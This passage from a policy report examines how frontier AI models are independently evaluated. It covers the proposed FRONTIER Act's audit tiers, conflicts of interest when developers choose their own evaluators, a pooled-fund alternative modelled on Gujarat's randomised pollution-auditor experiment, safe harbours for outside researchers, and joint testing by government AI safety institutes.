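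This gives companies a reason to volunteer that a purely voluntary scheme lacks. It also gives a pass financial value, so companies have more to gain from a lenient assessor. The state can at least monitor all the approved organisations, since there are at most five.

Virginia has commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful. A bill in Ohio would license them and let the state revoke the licence of any that lost its independence.

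### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size:

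| Tier | Size over the last three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | None, but must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit, plus a licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months |

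A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts the number of companies in the top tier at roughly five.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its safety policy. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems it needs, but the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

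The six-monthly reports in the top tier go further, because the verification organisation judges whether the safety policy is good enough. It needs a licence from a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who has to find that it is independent of the AI industry. The steps after each report are:

1. The organisation sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
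2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation what it will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the developer sends the government a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time improves on the private agreements. OpenAI commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face investigation before anyone else saw it. Under the bill, the government would already have the original report when the developer commented.

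The developer could still redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions. If the under secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the under secretary could review it against the original. Journalists and rival researchers could not start that review, and they could not get the full report through a freedom-of-information request because the bill exempts it.

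The bill's greatest weakness is that a very large developer chooses its own verification organisation from those with a licence. The bill bans fees that depend on results for the yearly audit, but the section on verification organisations has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. That section also doesn't limit how often a developer can switch organisations.

The bill penalises leniency by taking away an organisation's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This should make organisations more careful, but the government can impose the penalty only after a failure comes to light. Catastrophes are rare, whereas the contract comes up for renewal regularly. The bill also protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious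 injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the work without this protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection also gives them one less reason to be strict.

A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At that maximum, a month-long violation would cost about $30 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion a year. A developer could find it worth paying that much to refuse an evaluator for a few weeks and protect a product launch. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

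The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Kalkar and colleagues object that laws built around such disasters neglect more common harms, such as a faulty system that screens job applicants. This focus also limits how far the bill would regulate capability claims. A developer's report on a new model must include the results of its tests for catastrophic risk, and the developer can't knowingly give a false impression of them. That would cover a decision about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, but not scores on a mathematics benchmark published to impress customers.

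CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the idea of compulsory audits. A company that already works with outside evaluators loses little if its competitors must do the same. A federal law could also spare it from following different rules in every state. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reports that the bill, as introduced in July, would stop states from passing new laws on the auditing of developers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to make audits compulsory and independent, and not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

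They may get some of this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, which for now outsiders can examine only when a company invites them. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

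Setting the arrangements side by side shows how often the developer chooses its own tester:

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | Who picks the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission evaluations | Only by risking a fine | Commission | Commission |
| British and US government institutes | Yes | The institutes test models themselves | Taxpayers |
| White House Accord | Yes | Developer | Developer |
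| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | No | Apparently the developer | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 813 | Yes | Whoever orders the evaluation | Presumably whoever orders it |
| Connecticut pilot | Yes | Apparently the company, from up to five organisations | Presumably the company |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | Developer, from licensed organisations in the top tier | Developer |

### Separating payment from selection

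Kalkar and colleagues think that companies should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They compare today's system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities full of risky mortgages got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

Shopping around for an evaluator can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a model's dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent. The model wrongly passes 20% of the time if someone other than the developer assigns one evaluator, but 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5) if the developer can try them in turn until one passes it.

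Their proposal works like this:

1. A law makes companies pay fees in advance into a common fund, with larger or more complex cases paying more.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. The same oversight body that licenses evaluators houses the administrator, but each has its own governance.
3. Licensed evaluators bid for each job with a plan of what they would test and what evidence they would need.
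4. A committee chooses among the bids, judging quality before price and rotating the work among qualified bidders.
5. The company can object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
6. The fund pays the evaluator for completing stages of the work, whatever it finds.

Under the proposal, an arbitrator would also make a binding decision if a company refused to hand over information. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. These rules would help an evaluator like Apollo, which can describe the limits on its access at OpenAI but can't appeal them.

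The fund wouldn't have to be large by the industry's standards. If five companies each paid $20 million a year, it would receive $100 million a year, more than seven times what METR received in contributions in 2024. For a company that barely qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, $20 million would be about 0.6% of its average yearly spending on AI development. The difficulty is passing the law, because no company has a reason to give up its choice of evaluator voluntarily.

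Kalkar and colleagues offer several precedents, though none matches the proposal exactly. Publicly traded American companies pay compulsory fees to a board that oversees auditors, but they choose and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews their trial results, but they run the trials themselves. The closest match is Britain's financial regulator, which can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay, although it sometimes lets the firm appoint the expert.

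### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that this sort of system works comes from an experiment on industrial pollution. Gujarat, a state in western India, makes its more polluting factories hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's regulator to change this for some factories and not others.

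They took 473 factories and chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The old system produced largely false results. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles of soot and dust, but independent technicians who measured the same thing found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

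Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary from one factory to another), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

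This is much better evidence than a comparison of industries, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues propose something like the repeat measurements, with an oversight body reviewing a random selection of evaluations and part of the fund paying for replication. They don't propose a bonus for accuracy, which would be difficult to design for AI.

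Gujarat's approach is harder to apply to AI, because its technicians could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing the numbers. Two honest evaluators testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 could report very different scores, depending on the harness each used. A fund could pay for accuracy on a narrow question, such as whether a developer's published score can be reproduced with its stated method, but for a broad question, such as whether a model could help build a weapon, nobody has a correct answer to check the evaluator against.

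Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, Accenture sells OpenAI's products, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. If the fund excluded everyone with a tie to a developer or its rivals, it might have nobody left for some jobs. Kalkar and colleagues would spend some of the fund on training and on new evaluators, but this would take years to have much effect.

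Even so, the Gujarat result is directly relevant to the FRONTIER Act, because factories there also had to hire an outside auditor. With that requirement alone, the auditors' reports were mostly wrong about who broke the rules. AI evaluators probably care more about their scientific reputations than a typical pollution auditor does, and many got into the work because they worry about AI. Those are reasons to expect less dishonesty, but they would be a weak basis for a law that has to work for every licensed firm.

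### Testing without permission

Much of the evidence in this field has come from people whom no developer invited. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's bar exam percentile, and Singh and colleagues used a script to count the private variants on Chatbot Arena. Others face more risk, particularly if they try to make a model misbehave. Developers' terms of service often forbid the methods this requires, such as writing prompts to get around a model's safety training. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who use these methods can lose their accounts or face legal threats.

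Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the same work. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal from their prompts alone, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or an appeals process could restore suspended accounts.

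Several companies had already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, as is common in the software industry. But these promises often didn't cover research on how a model behaves, and some companies kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith, which gave researchers reason to worry if their findings embarrassed the company.

The EU's code of practice has moved developers closer to the proposal. Those that sign its chapter on safety promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data or ignore the developer's timetable for disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

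The promise covers evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so a student who buys an account has less protection. The FRONTIER Act's protection from lawsuits is narrower still and covers only licensed verification organisations. A general safe harbour would probably add more to public knowledge than another licensing scheme, with few drawbacks, because outsiders are good at finding problems that nobody thought to test for. It would not help with unreleased models, which outsiders can't access even if they have permission to test them.

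### Who runs the tests when governments cooperate

Governments have also tested models together, through an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of models in several languages and of their hacking skills in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

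Singapore led the work on languages in the second exercise. It ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide that other institutes used to label the answers, and led the analysis. Kenya labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. Kenya did more in the third exercise, which Singapore and Britain led. Kenya's researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into an international test. Only one other institute besides the leads contributed new tasks. But according to the reports, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used the leads' instruments.

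National wealth doesn't fully explain this. Canada didn't run a model in any of the exercises, as far as the reports show, while Australia ran its own tests in two of them. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Having one institute run all the tests also has advantages, since differences between harnesses can distort comparisons between languages as easily as comparisons between models.

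In the exercise on agents, AI judges graded the answers and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the exercise. Kenyan researchers, who could most easily have spotted wrongly graded answers in Kiswahili, had no control over the judges. Adan and colleagues can't show that this division of work caused the errors, but they recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

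Their study of twelve African evaluation projects suggests that money for computing wouldn't be enough. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona, which tested how well AI could read them. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, which many universities could afford, yet African researchers neither designed the test nor analysed the results. By contrast, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI controlled its own grant and used about 20 hours of computing on specialised chips for a study of speech recognition. Its project was one of only two that Adan and colleagues rated as highly independent, though a lack of money still limited what it could do.

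None of the twelve projects reported access to a model before its release, so their findings came after the developer had decided to sell it. European regulators have a stronger legal position because the Commission can now demand access. But in the July 2025 exercise, before the Commission had that power, its AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed.
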